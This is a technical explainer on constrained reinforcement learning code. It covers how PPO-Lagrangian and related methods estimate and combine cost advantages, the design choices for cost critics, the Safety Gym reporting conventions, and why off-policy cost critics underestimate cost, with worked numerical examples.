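# Cost Critics, Cost Discounting, Cost Normalization and Early Termination in Constrained Reinforcement Learning Code

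## How constrained reinforcement learning code turns costs into a policy update

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a simulated robot's speed and the direction of nearby obstacles), chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which is often 1 on a step where the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. The agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost under a limit that a person sets.

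The policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that maps a state to probabilities over actions, and training adjusts the network's weights to make useful actions more likely. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to an end, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Many algorithms discount this sum by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

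A return alone gives little guidance, since it arrives after perhaps a thousand actions and does not single out the ones that mattered. Algorithms therefore estimate how good each state and each action is. The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it keeps following its policy. Nobody knows the true value, so a second neural network, the critic, learns to predict it from experience. Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and the advantage is the gap between the two:

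$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

An action has a positive advantage when it is expected to bring more future reward than the policy's average action in that state. The same definitions work with cost in place of reward, and *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) gives both versions. For cost, these are a cost value $V_C$, which a cost critic predicts, and a cost advantage $A_C$. A positive cost advantage is undesirable, because it means the action is expected to bring more future cost than the policy's average action.

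### The constrained problem

The formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which researchers usually trace to Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. With a single cost the problem is

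$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected cumulative cost and d the cost limit.

This definition of a CMDP leaves open how rewards and costs are added up over time, so two programmers can both solve "the CMDP" but use different sums. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) notes that the reward objective can be a discounted sum over an infinite horizon, a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, or a long-run average, and that the cost constraint likewise takes the form of an expected or average return. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) writes the most popular version with a cost discount factor $\gamma_c$ that need not equal the reward discount factor.

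The constraint also applies only to the average cost across episodes. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth has a mean of 25, which exactly satisfies a limit of 25, so it helps to read the mean alongside the spread. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports that, on the hardest of three simulated driving settings, 39.2% of the baseline's evaluation episodes exceeded the limit of 25 and 31.6% exceeded 100.

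Ray and colleagues gave two reasons not to simply subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. First, no formula converts a desired safety level into the right penalty before training. A penalty that is too small yields unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may stop the agent learning anything. Second, a penalty that produces a safe policy by the end of training doesn't guarantee safety during training.

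Lagrangian methods keep the penalty but let it move. They replace the constrained problem with

$$\max_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi_\theta) - \lambda \,\big(J_C(\pi_\theta) - d\big)$$

where θ stands for the policy network's weights and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the weight on cost. While the policy breaks the limit, λ rises and cost weighs more. Once the policy is back under the limit, λ falls and reward takes over again. Wachi and colleagues point to the algebra that makes this convenient. If reward and cost share one discount factor, the value of the combined signal r − λc equals the value of the reward minus λ times the value of the cost, so a program can estimate the two separately and mix them afterwards. With different discount factors that identity no longer holds for any single discounted signal, although code can still do the mixing.

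### One update of PPO-Lagrangian, step by step

The usual baseline is PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues tested. OpenAI released its code as Safety Starter Agents with the *Safety Gym* announcement. The underlying algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep one batch of data from changing the policy too much, PPO removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%.

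Each update begins by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch. Tetteh and Fleming use 20,000 steps, which makes 20 episodes when each lasts 1,000 steps. For every step, OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of constrained reinforcement learning algorithms, stores the state, action, reward, cost and each critic's prediction. The programmer must also choose whether an episode ends when the agent breaks the limit, which affects the value estimates as well as the episode's length. When an episode terminates, OmniSafe sets the value of everything after the last step to zero, for both reward and cost. When a time limit truncates the episode, OmniSafe uses the critics' predictions for the final state, because the future still has value even though the simulation stopped.

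Next come the advantages. Nearly all PPO code computes them with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). The method starts from the critic's one-step surprise. For cost this is

$$\delta^C_t = c_t + \gamma_c V_C(s_{t+1}) - V_C(s_t)$$

that is, the cost just incurred plus the discounted prediction for the next state, minus the prediction for the current one. If the critic had foreseen everything, δ would be zero on average. The estimate then adds up the surprises from step t to the end of the episode, with weights that shrink:

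$$\hat A^C_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma_c \lambda_{GAE})^k \, \delta^C_{t+k}$$

The reward version has the same form, with $r$, $\gamma$ and $V$ in place of $c$, $\gamma_c$ and $V_C$. The blending parameter $\lambda_{GAE}$ is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. At $\lambda_{GAE} = 1$, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel out and the estimate depends on observed outcomes, so it is unbiased but noisy. At $\lambda_{GAE} = 0$, only the first temporal-difference error remains, so the estimate has little noise but includes any bias in the critic.

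Suppose a robot three steps from a collision incurs costs of 0, 0 and 1 before the episode terminates, and the cost critic predicted 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three states. With $\gamma_c$ = 0.99 and $\lambda_{GAE}$ = 0.95, the temporal-difference errors are 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.295, 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.292 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The weight on each later error shrinks by a factor of 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405, so the first action receives a cost advantage of 0.295 + 0.9405 × 0.292 + 0.8845 × 0.2, about 0.75. The last action receives only 0.2, because the critic had already predicted most of the collision's cost.

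The programmer makes two more choices in this calculation. The first is whether a separate network predicts cost, the cost critic shares layers with the reward critic, or a single network predicts the combined signal. The second is the cost discount factor. *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of another library, SafePO, lists 0.99 for discounting and 0.95 for both blending parameters. With those settings, a surprise 50 steps ahead enters the sum at less than 5% of its size. Costs further away reach the estimate mostly through the critic's predictions, so how much the policy learns about them depends on the quality of the critic.

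Now the program has two advantages for every action and needs one. OmniSafe and SafePO both use

$$\hat A = \frac{\hat A_R - \lambda \hat A_C}{1 + \lambda}$$

Dividing by 1 + λ prevents the combined number from growing with λ, growth that would act like a larger learning rate. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) omits this division and subtracts one weighted term per constraint.

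Suppose the robot's first action has a cost advantage of 0.75 and a reward advantage of 0.6, since it was also the fastest way to the goal. At λ = 0.5, the combined advantage is (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.75) / 1.5 = 0.15, so PPO makes the action more likely even though it leads to a crash. At λ = 1, the combined advantage is (0.6 − 0.75) / 2 = −0.075, so PPO makes the action less likely. The sign changes at λ = 0.8, but this threshold depends on the size of the cost advantage. If every cost advantage in the batch were halved, λ would have to reach 1.6 before the policy started to avoid the crash. The remaining choice is whether and how to rescale the cost signal before combining it with the reward signal.

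PPO then takes several gradient steps on the combined advantage, reusing the same batch, which also trains the critics. In OmniSafe the default target for a state is its advantage plus the old prediction, so the cost critic in the example should move its prediction for the first state from 0.2 towards 0.95. Details differ between implementations. Belouadah and colleagues, whose method extends the same loop, fit the critics before the policy and apply PPO's clipping to reward and cost separately, whereas OmniSafe combines the two advantages before clipping.

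That leaves λ. The program takes the episodes that finished during the epoch, adds up the raw costs in each, and averages. Tetteh and Fleming write this out as

$$\hat J_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_e} c_{e,t}$$

with N finished episodes, of which episode e lasts $T_e$ steps. No discount factor appears. The textbook update, which OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* page also gives, is

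$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda(\hat J_C - d)\big)$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ is a learning rate.

SafePO, like Tetteh and Fleming, passes the update for λ to Adam, an optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so λ changes differently than the formula implies. SafePO's example starts λ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035 and a limit of 25, then uses an episode cost of 50. The formula would raise λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876, but Adam's first step is about 0.035 whatever the excess over the limit, so λ rises only to 0.036. Ten epochs at the same excess bring it to roughly 0.35, and a steady excess of 250 would raise it no faster. In the robot example, the formula would have started pushing the policy away from the crash after one update, while Adam would need more than twenty.

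Implementations also differ in when they update λ. OmniSafe's code updates it before the policy, so the new weight applies to the batch that triggered the change, although its documentation describes the λ update as the last step. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and Belouadah and colleagues update λ last, so the new value takes effect an epoch later. Either way, λ lags behind the policy. According to Belouadah and colleagues, this lag leaves the policy unsafe while λ is still small and too conservative once λ has grown large, so training swings back and forth across the limit.

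### The Safety Gym protocol

Most of the numbers that papers report for such training runs trace back to Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray and colleagues introduced at OpenAI. Its simulated robots (a simple point robot, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. Eighteen of its environments have constraints, and the layout changes at random every episode. The environments return a cost at each step, by default 1 for an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues left the form of the constraint to the algorithm and the limit to the human designer.

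The experimental setup in "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" became the convention. Return and cost are both undiscounted sums over an episode of 1,000 steps. All unsafe interactions count toward one constraint with a cost limit of d = 25, which allows the robot to be in an unsafe situation on 2.5% of its steps. The paper tracks the average episode return, the average cumulative cost per episode, and the cost rate throughout training.

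The cost rate is the sum of all costs since the start of training divided by the number of environment steps taken. It describes how much harm the learning process did, where the other two describe the policy that training has reached at that point. It also comes with a simple test. If $\rho_c$ is the cost rate and $T_{ep}$ the average episode length, the run satisfied its limit on average when

$$\rho_c \, T_{ep} \le d$$

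With 1,000-step episodes and d = 25, the threshold is a cost rate of 0.025. A run of 10 million steps, the length Ray and colleagues used for the point robot and the car, may therefore contain up to 250,000 unsafe steps. A run with 400,000 has a cost rate of 0.04, or 40 per episode, and fails. The test depends on the episode length, which was constant in Safety Gym but is affected by the policy if the code ends episodes on a violation.

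Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that a bad start can be averaged out over a much longer run. They ranked any agent that breaks the cost limit below any agent that keeps it. Between two agents that keep it, one ranks higher only if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. To compare algorithms across environments, they divided each result by what unconstrained PPO achieved in the same environment.

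On that scale, averaged over the eighteen environments, PPO-Lagrangian kept 24% of the unconstrained return and 2.6% of the unconstrained excess over the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and others published in 2017, kept 78% of the return but 59% of the excess. In the 2017 paper, CPO had outperformed Lagrangian methods. Ray and colleagues attributed the reversal to approximation errors in CPO and to harder environments. They also mention leaving out a component of the original CPO, a learned failure predictor that reshaped the cost signal. They did not test how much of the difference this explains, so the best-known ranking in the field compares both algorithms and treatments of cost. Each result comes from three random seeds and hand-tuned settings, and the team warned against treating the scores as the best these algorithms could do.

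SafePO's example code follows the same convention, setting the limit at 25, and Tetteh and Fleming still used d = 25, with γ = 0.99, in 2026. Their results also show why it helps to read cost alongside return. In their car-racing environment, none of the trained policies completed a stage of the track, and lower cost largely reflected less distance travelled.

### What the tables report and what the policy learns from

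OmniSafe adds up an episode's original costs, without discounting or rescaling, and logs the sum, which it also uses to update λ. This sum is the figure in a paper's tables. The policy is trained on a discounted and often rescaled estimate instead. The code rescales the costs if the programmer switched that on, then uses the discount, the critic and GAE to estimate the advantage, which it may adjust further before updating the policy.

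The undiscounted episode cost in a results table can differ greatly from the discounted cost. If a policy takes 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode, the table lists a cost of 25, but the discounted sum from the first state is about 2.5 at $\gamma_c$ = 0.99. That sum rises to about 22 if all 25 unsafe steps come at the start of the episode and falls to about 0.001 if they come at the end, while the cost in the table stays at 25.

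λ connects the two routes, and this is the best argument that the mismatch might not matter much. It keeps rising for as long as the undiscounted average exceeds d, so if the policy sees every cost at a tenth of its size, a multiplier ten times as large will make up for it, provided training lasts long enough for λ to get there and no upper bound stops it. But λ multiplies near and distant costs alike. A cost 500 steps away carries less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one at $\gamma_c$ = 0.99, and no value of λ changes that ratio.

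## Separate, shared or combined networks for predicting cost

The cost advantage in a PPO-Lagrangian update depends on a prediction of future cost, but the algorithm doesn't specify which network makes it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward critic and a separate cost critic as the usual pair in safe actor-critic methods, and OmniSafe and SafePO both use this design. Other implementations give one network two outputs, train a single critic on the reward minus the penalty, or use no cost critic and rely on the costs observed in each episode. All of these designs would give the policy the same update on average if the networks were perfect and reward and cost shared one discount factor. They differ in practice because of the errors the networks make while they are still learning.

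### A separate cost critic

A separate cost critic has its own weights and optimizer, and its training does not use the multiplier λ. The code uses λ only when it combines the reward and cost advantages, so a new λ takes full effect in the same update.

Safe policies produce few costs for the critic to learn from. A policy that exactly meets a limit of 25 over 1,000-step episodes yields about 500 unsafe steps in a 20,000-step epoch. The critic's targets are less sparse than the costs themselves, because a violation raises the discounted future cost of the hundred or so states before it. But violations can cluster in a few episodes, and in all the others every target is zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) trained policies for a cost limit of zero, and 99% of episodes had no violation on a task in which a simulated car circles inside a boundary. At that rate, about 82% of 20-episode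 epochs contain no cost (0.99²⁰). Fitting the critic to an epoch without costs pushes its predictions towards zero everywhere.

This problem is hard to see in the training loss. If the target is 1 in 1% of states and 0 in the rest, a critic that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.01. But such a critic is useless to the policy. With $V_C = 0$ everywhere, the temporal-difference error is just the cost of the current step, so an action's advantage estimate reflects only costs that actually follow it soon enough for GAE to give them weight.

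Two ablations suggest that stabilizing the cost critic helps. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds a regularization term to the cost critic's training. Without that term, cumulative cost in a Safety Gym goal task converged more slowly and varied more, and in a harder version of the task both reward and cost varied much more. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) learns from a fixed dataset and penalizes critics whose predictions for neighbouring states are inconsistent. In a small tabular problem with a cost limit of 0.1, removing the penalty raised average cost from 0.014 to 0.323 and lowered reward from 0.788 to 0.684. Removing either of the method's two other components had no measurable effect. The tabular result isolates the effect of the critics, but it may not carry over to neural networks that read a robot's sensors.

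### One critic for the penalized reward

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) introduced RCPO, which subtracts the penalty from each reward, giving r − λc, and trains one critic on the result. This turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, so an unconstrained actor-critic algorithm can run on it without any new network.

RCPO also uses a guiding penalty so that it can constrain quantities such as the average torque in a robot's motors. A critic learns by relating the value of one state to the value of the next, and an average over the whole episode can't be broken up that way. RCPO therefore updates the policy using the discounted penalty, but updates λ using the measured value of the real constraint. The convergence proof assumes that every policy at a local minimum of the discounted penalty also satisfies the real constraint.

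In simulation, RCPO's average torque ranged from 15.2% to 26.7% across six robots, against a limit of 25%. With a fixed λ of 0.1, it ranged from 13.6% to 32.8%, depending on the robot. This experiment compares an adaptive penalty with a fixed one, so it doesn't show whether one critic works better than two.

The weak point of the combined critic is that its target moves whenever λ moves. Tessler and colleagues dealt with this in theory by giving the critic the largest learning rate, the policy a smaller one and λ the smallest, so that the critic has nearly caught up before λ changes much. To see what happens when it hasn't, suppose the critic has fully learned the value for $\lambda_{old}$ and the program then raises the multiplier to $\lambda_{new}$. Working through the definitions, the one-step temporal-difference error becomes

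$$\delta = \delta^R - \lambda_{old}\,\delta^C - (\lambda_{new} - \lambda_{old})\,c$$

whereas separate critics would give $\delta^R - \lambda_{new}\,\delta^C$. The new multiplier applies only to the cost of the current step. Everything that the critic anticipates still carries the old one.

The robot three steps from a collision had cost errors of 0.295, 0.292 and 0.2. If λ rises from 0.5 to 1, the first step should receive a penalty of 0.295 but gets 0.148. The last step, when the collision happens, should receive only 0.2 because the critic had already predicted most of the cost, but it gets 0.6. GAE corrects much of this error when the collision is only a few steps away, so the first action's total penalty is 0.82 when it should be 0.75. It can't do the same for collisions far ahead, which affect the estimate mainly through the critic.

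Whether this matters in practice depends on how fast λ changes. With SafePO's defaults, λ initially changes by about 0.035 per epoch, and PPO-Lagrangian trains its critics for up to 40 rounds per epoch, so a combined critic would probably adjust quickly enough. A program that updates λ in proportion to the excess cost can change it far more abruptly.

Off-policy algorithms, which reuse experience from earlier policies stored in a replay buffer, need to store each step's cost and reward as separate values. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020), which adapts RCPO to this setting, stores them this way so that r − λc can be computed with the current multiplier. If the buffer held rewards with the penalty already subtracted, the critic would train on a mixture of outdated multipliers. The combined critic also does not suit algorithms such as CPO, which need the cost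 advantage on its own, and it forces cost to share the reward's discount factor.

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) built and compared a combined critic and a decomposed one in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*. Their combined version, SafeDQN, trains one Q-network on r − λc and adjusts λ after every episode in proportion to how far the episode's cost is above or below the limit. They point out that a large change in λ forces the whole network to adapt, which is slow.

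Their alternative, SafeDSR, splits the prediction into parts. One network turns each state and action into a vector of features. Another predicts the discounted sum of the feature vectors that the policy will encounter from there on. Two small sets of weights then convert that prediction into a future reward Q and a future cost K, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest Q − λK. Because λ is used only in that last step, the networks don't have to relearn anything when λ changes.

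The test was a two-dimensional maze with one, two or three rooms, in which each step inside a cost zone adds a cost of 1 and the limit is 5. With one room, SafeDQN and SafeDSR both leveled off at about 70% of episodes reaching the goal safely. With two and three rooms, SafeDSR passed 60% and 30% respectively after 500,000 steps. SafeDQN did far worse, although it could reach a much higher rate in the two-room maze with longer training. This improvement fits the explanation that a combined critic learns the right thing slowly.

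SafeDSR also trains its features to reconstruct the input, freezes them partway through training, and draws a fifth of each training batch from past steps with rare rewards or costs. Any of these could help by itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network design. Girstl and colleagues also tuned SafeDSR for the study but ran the algorithms from OmniSafe at their default settings, so its lead over those algorithms is weak evidence that its design is better.

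They also moved the cost zones after training. Updating only the small reward and cost weights was enough to make the agent take a new route around a square obstacle it had never encountered. A combined Q-network has no separate reward and cost weights to update in this way.

### One trunk with two outputs

A network with a shared trunk is a middle option between one network and two, since its early layers feed both a reward output and a cost output. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) uses this design to control a power grid, with one encoder that processes the state for both a reward critic and a safety critic.

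One argument for sharing is that it saves computation. Girstl and colleagues object to fully separate networks because both have to learn the same dynamics, which takes a lot of unnecessary computation. Sharing might also help when costs are sparse. In many benchmarks, reward arrives on almost every step, so training the reward output can help the trunk learn features such as position and speed, which the cost output then uses. This only works if the two outputs need similar features. Tracking hazards that don't affect the reward does little to improve reward predictions, but the cost output needs those features most.

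The main risk is that the larger loss shapes the trunk. The usual training loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = \beta_r (\text{reward error})^2 + \beta_c (\text{cost error})^2$$

Suppose reward predictions are typically off by 2 and cost predictions by 0.2, and both loss weights are 1. The reward term in the squared-error loss is then 100 times larger. The gradient reaching the trunk depends on the error multiplied by the output layer's weights. An output with values ten times larger tends to have larger weights too, so the reward gradient reaching the trunk may be 10 to 100 times larger than the cost gradient. With separate networks the imbalance hardly matters, because Adam rescales each network's steps separately. In a shared trunk, Adam rescales the combined gradient, so the cost gradient stays small relative to the reward gradient.

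The imbalance can also go the other way. Early in training, an unconstrained policy may incur costs of 60 or more per episode while earning little reward, so the cost output has more influence on the trunk. The programmer can set $\beta_c$ to compensate, as SafeDSR does with separate weights for its reward, cost and reconstruction losses, but the right value changes as the policy gets safer.

There seems to be no published ablation that compares a shared trunk with separate networks in the same constrained algorithm while keeping everything else fixed. The argument about loss scales is sound within its limits, but nobody seems to have measured how much this choice affects reported cost.

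### No cost critic, and λ_GAE as the dial in between

The simplest design estimates cost without a network. After each episode, the program adds up the discounted costs that followed each action and uses the sum as that action's cost estimate. This Monte Carlo estimate has no bias from a badly trained critic and avoids the time needed to train one.

Its weakness is noise, and rare violations are the worst case. Suppose one episode in 20 ends in a collision that costs 1, and some action raises the risk from 5% to 6%. The cost of a single episode has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so detecting the 0.01 difference at two standard errors takes roughly 1,900 episodes. An epoch often contains 20. Policy gradients pool evidence over many states and epochs, so the problem is less severe in practice.

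GAE's blending parameter, $\lambda_{GAE}$, sets how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic's predictions rather than the recorded costs. In the robot example, the first action's cost advantage is 0.295 at $\lambda_{GAE}$ = 0, 0.75 at 0.95 and 0.78 at 1. The gap is small because the critic was fairly good. If the critic had learned nothing and predicted 0 in every state, the first action's cost advantage would be 0 at $\lambda_{GAE}$ = 0, about 0.88 at 0.95 and 0.98 at 1.

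The difference grows with the delay between action and collision. With a blind critic, a collision 100 steps after the action has a weight of 0.2% if $\lambda_{GAE}$ = 0.95 and 37% if $\lambda_{GAE}$ = 1. If the cost critic seems worse than the reward critic, which is likely when violations are rare, that is a reason to set $\lambda_{GAE}$ higher for cost, although this adds noise to an already noisy estimate. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams of agents, gives cost its own $\lambda_{GAE}$ and uses a cost discount factor of 1, so $\lambda_{GAE}$ alone sets how quickly the weight of later prediction errors decays.

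Setting $\lambda_{GAE}$ to 1 is not quite the same as having no critic, although Wagner and colleagues describe their critic-free runs that way. With a critic, GAE at 1 gives the observed cost minus the state's predicted cost. Without a critic, the estimate is just the observed cost, so the robot's last action before the collision gets 1 instead of 0.2, even though most of the danger was there before the robot chose it. Subtracting the prediction doesn't change the average direction of the policy update, but it removes noise that comes from some states being more dangerous than others.

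Evidence on whether to drop the critic is mixed. Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO, which uses a critic, with direct Monte Carlo optimization on a small grid where a rover has to avoid rocks. RCPO converged faster and varied less between runs at permitted failure probabilities of both 1% and 50%.

### The SB-TRPO comparison

Wagner and colleagues reached a different conclusion on larger tasks. Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, aims for zero cost. In every update it finds the largest cost reduction possible within a limited change to the policy, requires a fraction β of that reduction, and uses the rest of the change to increase reward. The main version uses no critics. They argue that this saves computation and avoids harm from inaccurate critics.

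An ablation replaced the Monte Carlo estimates with critics and GAE at $\lambda_{GAE}$ = 0.95. The table gives the safe reward, which counts return only from episodes without violations, followed by the share of such episodes.

| Advantage estimate | β | Car Goal | Point Goal | Car Circle | Swimmer Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.75 | 1.4 / 0.66 | 1.6 / 0.68 | 7.5 / 0.99 | 48 / 0.98 |
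| GAE | 0.75 | 5.9 / 0.40 | 5.0 / 0.51 | 10.2 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.00 |
| GAE | 0.80 | 2.3 / 0.62 | 1.7 / 0.69 | 8.0 / 0.99 | 18 / 0.98 |

At β = 0.75, the critics raised the reward and lowered safety on the three navigation tasks. On Car Goal, the share of safe episodes dropped from 66% to 40%. The pattern reversed on the swimming robot. The policy with critics stayed safe and earned almost no reward, though rewards on that task vary widely between runs.

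In the last row, raising β by only 0.05 returned the GAE version to 62% safe episodes on Car Goal, with a somewhat higher reward than the Monte Carlo version, and made the two nearly indistinguishable on Point Goal. Most of the apparent effect of critics on safety in the first two rows was therefore a shift along the trade-off between reward and cost, which the programmer can undo by adjusting β.

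The ablation also can't isolate the effect of the cost critic. The code has one variant that adds only a reward critic and another that adds critics for both reward and cost, but the results are labeled only "GAE". If the reward-only variant produced them, all three rows use the same cost estimate and the table contains no evidence on cost critics. If the other variant did, the reward and cost critics were added at the same time. A reward critic alone could explain the navigation results, since a less noisy reward signal would help the policy optimize reward more aggressively.

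The reward figures may not be comparable either, because versions of the paper define safe reward differently. An earlier version averages the return over safe episodes only, while a revised one averages over all episodes and counts unsafe ones as 0. The Monte Carlo figure of 1.4 matches the revised definition, since the earlier figure for the same setting was 2.1, and 2.1 × 0.66 is about 1.4. Under that definition, the GAE figure of 5.9 implies an average return of nearly 15 in safe episodes. But the two baselines that earned the most on this task, with average costs of 86 and 110 per episode, got only about 6. The 5.9 may therefore still follow the older definition, in which case the comparable number is about 2.4 and the reward gain from critics is much smaller than in the table.

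Omitting the critics saves computation. On Point Goal, an update took 0.26 time units per epoch without critics and 8.12 with them, about 31 times as long. The saving may not matter for algorithms that spend most of their time in the simulator.

### Why off-policy critics underestimate cost

PPO and the other on-policy methods above discard each batch after one update. Off-policy algorithms reuse old experience so they need less simulation, and usually learn $Q_C(s,a)$, the expected future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Updating the policy to favor actions with a low predicted cost then creates a systematic error.

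Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and the critic's prediction for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The lower prediction is 4 three times out of four and 6 otherwise, so it averages 4.5. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction averages almost exactly 4. Each prediction's error averages zero, but the policy tends to select actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

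The error also accumulates, because the critic's target for one state includes its prediction for the next. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bias of −0.01 at every step builds up to −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1. Reward critics have the opposite bias, because a policy that maximizes predicted reward picks actions whose reward is overestimated.

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) measured the bias of the cost critic in SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the off-policy algorithm soft actor-critic. They compared the critic's prediction with the average discounted cost over 100 episodes of the current policy. The critic severely underestimated cost, and the policy exceeded its cost limit.

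Prediction errors do more damage for cost than for reward. A reward critic can be wrong about every value and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly. Some programs also compare the cost prediction with a fixed limit to update λ, so the predicted value itself must be accurate. If the true cost is 30, the limit 25 and the prediction 20, λ falls while the policy is breaking the limit. PPO-Lagrangian avoids this failure because it updates λ from the costs measured in the episodes.

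Their remedy, called conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains several cost critics on the same data from different random starting weights. It then uses a deliberately pessimistic prediction:

$$\hat Q_C^{UCB}(s,a) = \text{mean of the critics} + k \times \text{their standard deviation}$$

If four critics predict costs of 3, 4, 5 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.87. Adding k standard deviations to the mean gives the policy a cost estimate of 5.9 at k = 0.5 and 8.7 at k = 2. The critics disagree more about actions with little data, so the estimate rises and the policy avoids those actions. With plenty of data, the critics agree and the added term disappears.

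Pessimism shrinks the set of policies that appear to satisfy the limit, so it can reduce reward. CAL counters this with an extra quadratic penalty that keeps the policy from oscillating across the limit. The policy then collects most of its data near one solution, where the critics' predictions move closer together, and this shrinks the pessimistic margin added to the cost estimate.

The ablation of k is the best evidence for the ensemble. With k = 0, the policy uses the plain average of the critics. Violations then rose sharply, and on two Safety Gym tasks the policy never settled below the limit. Larger values of k generally lowered cost, but beyond a certain point they also held back reward. The number of critics mattered less. Adding critics generally lowered cost, but the benefit was clear only on the hardest task tested and small on easier ones. Sparse costs remained a problem. On a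 button-pressing task where violations are rare, the prediction was meant to be pessimistic but did not exceed the true cost early in training.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses cost critics to block dangerous actions while the agent is running, also finds a benefit from several critics. Average return rose from 0.770 with one critic to 0.836 with two and 0.898 with four. Cost was lowest with four critics, at 0.920, but higher with two (1.360) than with one (1.240).

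Pessimism about cost is especially common in offline learning, where the agent can't collect new data to correct a wrong prediction. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) requires the cost critic to output at least a set value for unsafe actions and for actions that the dataset doesn't cover. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) instead uses the lower of two cost critics, with the stated aim of preventing overestimation. This is the standard correction for reward critics, applied to cost without flipping the sign. The paper's critics predict the costs of a policy that pursues the task rather than low predicted cost, so the argument about minimizing predicted cost doesn't directly apply. But the lower of two noisy predictions is still too low on average, and in a safety filter that error lets more dangerous actions through.

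On-policy critics can also underestimate costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of cost critics in CPO and in a Lagrangian method with the average over 1,000 episodes, and found them consistently too low during training. The paper attributes this to the same preference for underestimated actions. That explanation fits these algorithms less well, because their critics learn state values from observed costs and never take a minimum over actions. A critic that starts near zero and learns slowly from sparse costs would also underestimate them.

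The bias is also less clearly harmful here. If an on-policy critic is too low by the same amount b in every state, each temporal-difference error rises by (1 − $\gamma_c$)b. At the usual settings, this adds about 0.17b to the cost advantage of nearly every action, so it doesn't favour one action over another. Errors do harm when they are uneven and make dangerous states look almost as safe as the rest.

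The remedy that Gao and colleagues tested fits this reading. It stores unsafe states in a memory and adds a cost to states that resemble them, so it raises predicted costs mainly in dangerous regions. It reduced violations, with returns similar to or better than the baselines'. When they replaced the added cost with a fixed constant, returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

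### Several constraints, and language models

The usual Safety Gym protocol has a single cost, so one cost critic is enough. Real robots have many limits, on joint angles, torques, speeds and contacts, and each needs its own multiplier. This causes the most trouble for a combined critic, because its target changes whenever any multiplier does.

*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses K + 1 separate critics, one for the reward and one for each of K constraints. Memory and training time grow with every constraint, and each cost critic learns only from events for its own constraint, which are rarer than the events for all constraints combined. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), by Yunho Kim and colleagues, trains walking robots using one cost network with an output for each constraint, which keeps the added computation small. The outputs share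 a trunk, so a constraint with large numerical values can dominate the trunk's training unless the programmer rescales the costs.

*SafeDiSTL* combines the two approaches for teams of agents. One central network predicts the team's cost, and a second network, shared by all agents, predicts each agent's portion of that cost from its own observations. An additional loss term pushes the two sets of predictions to agree.

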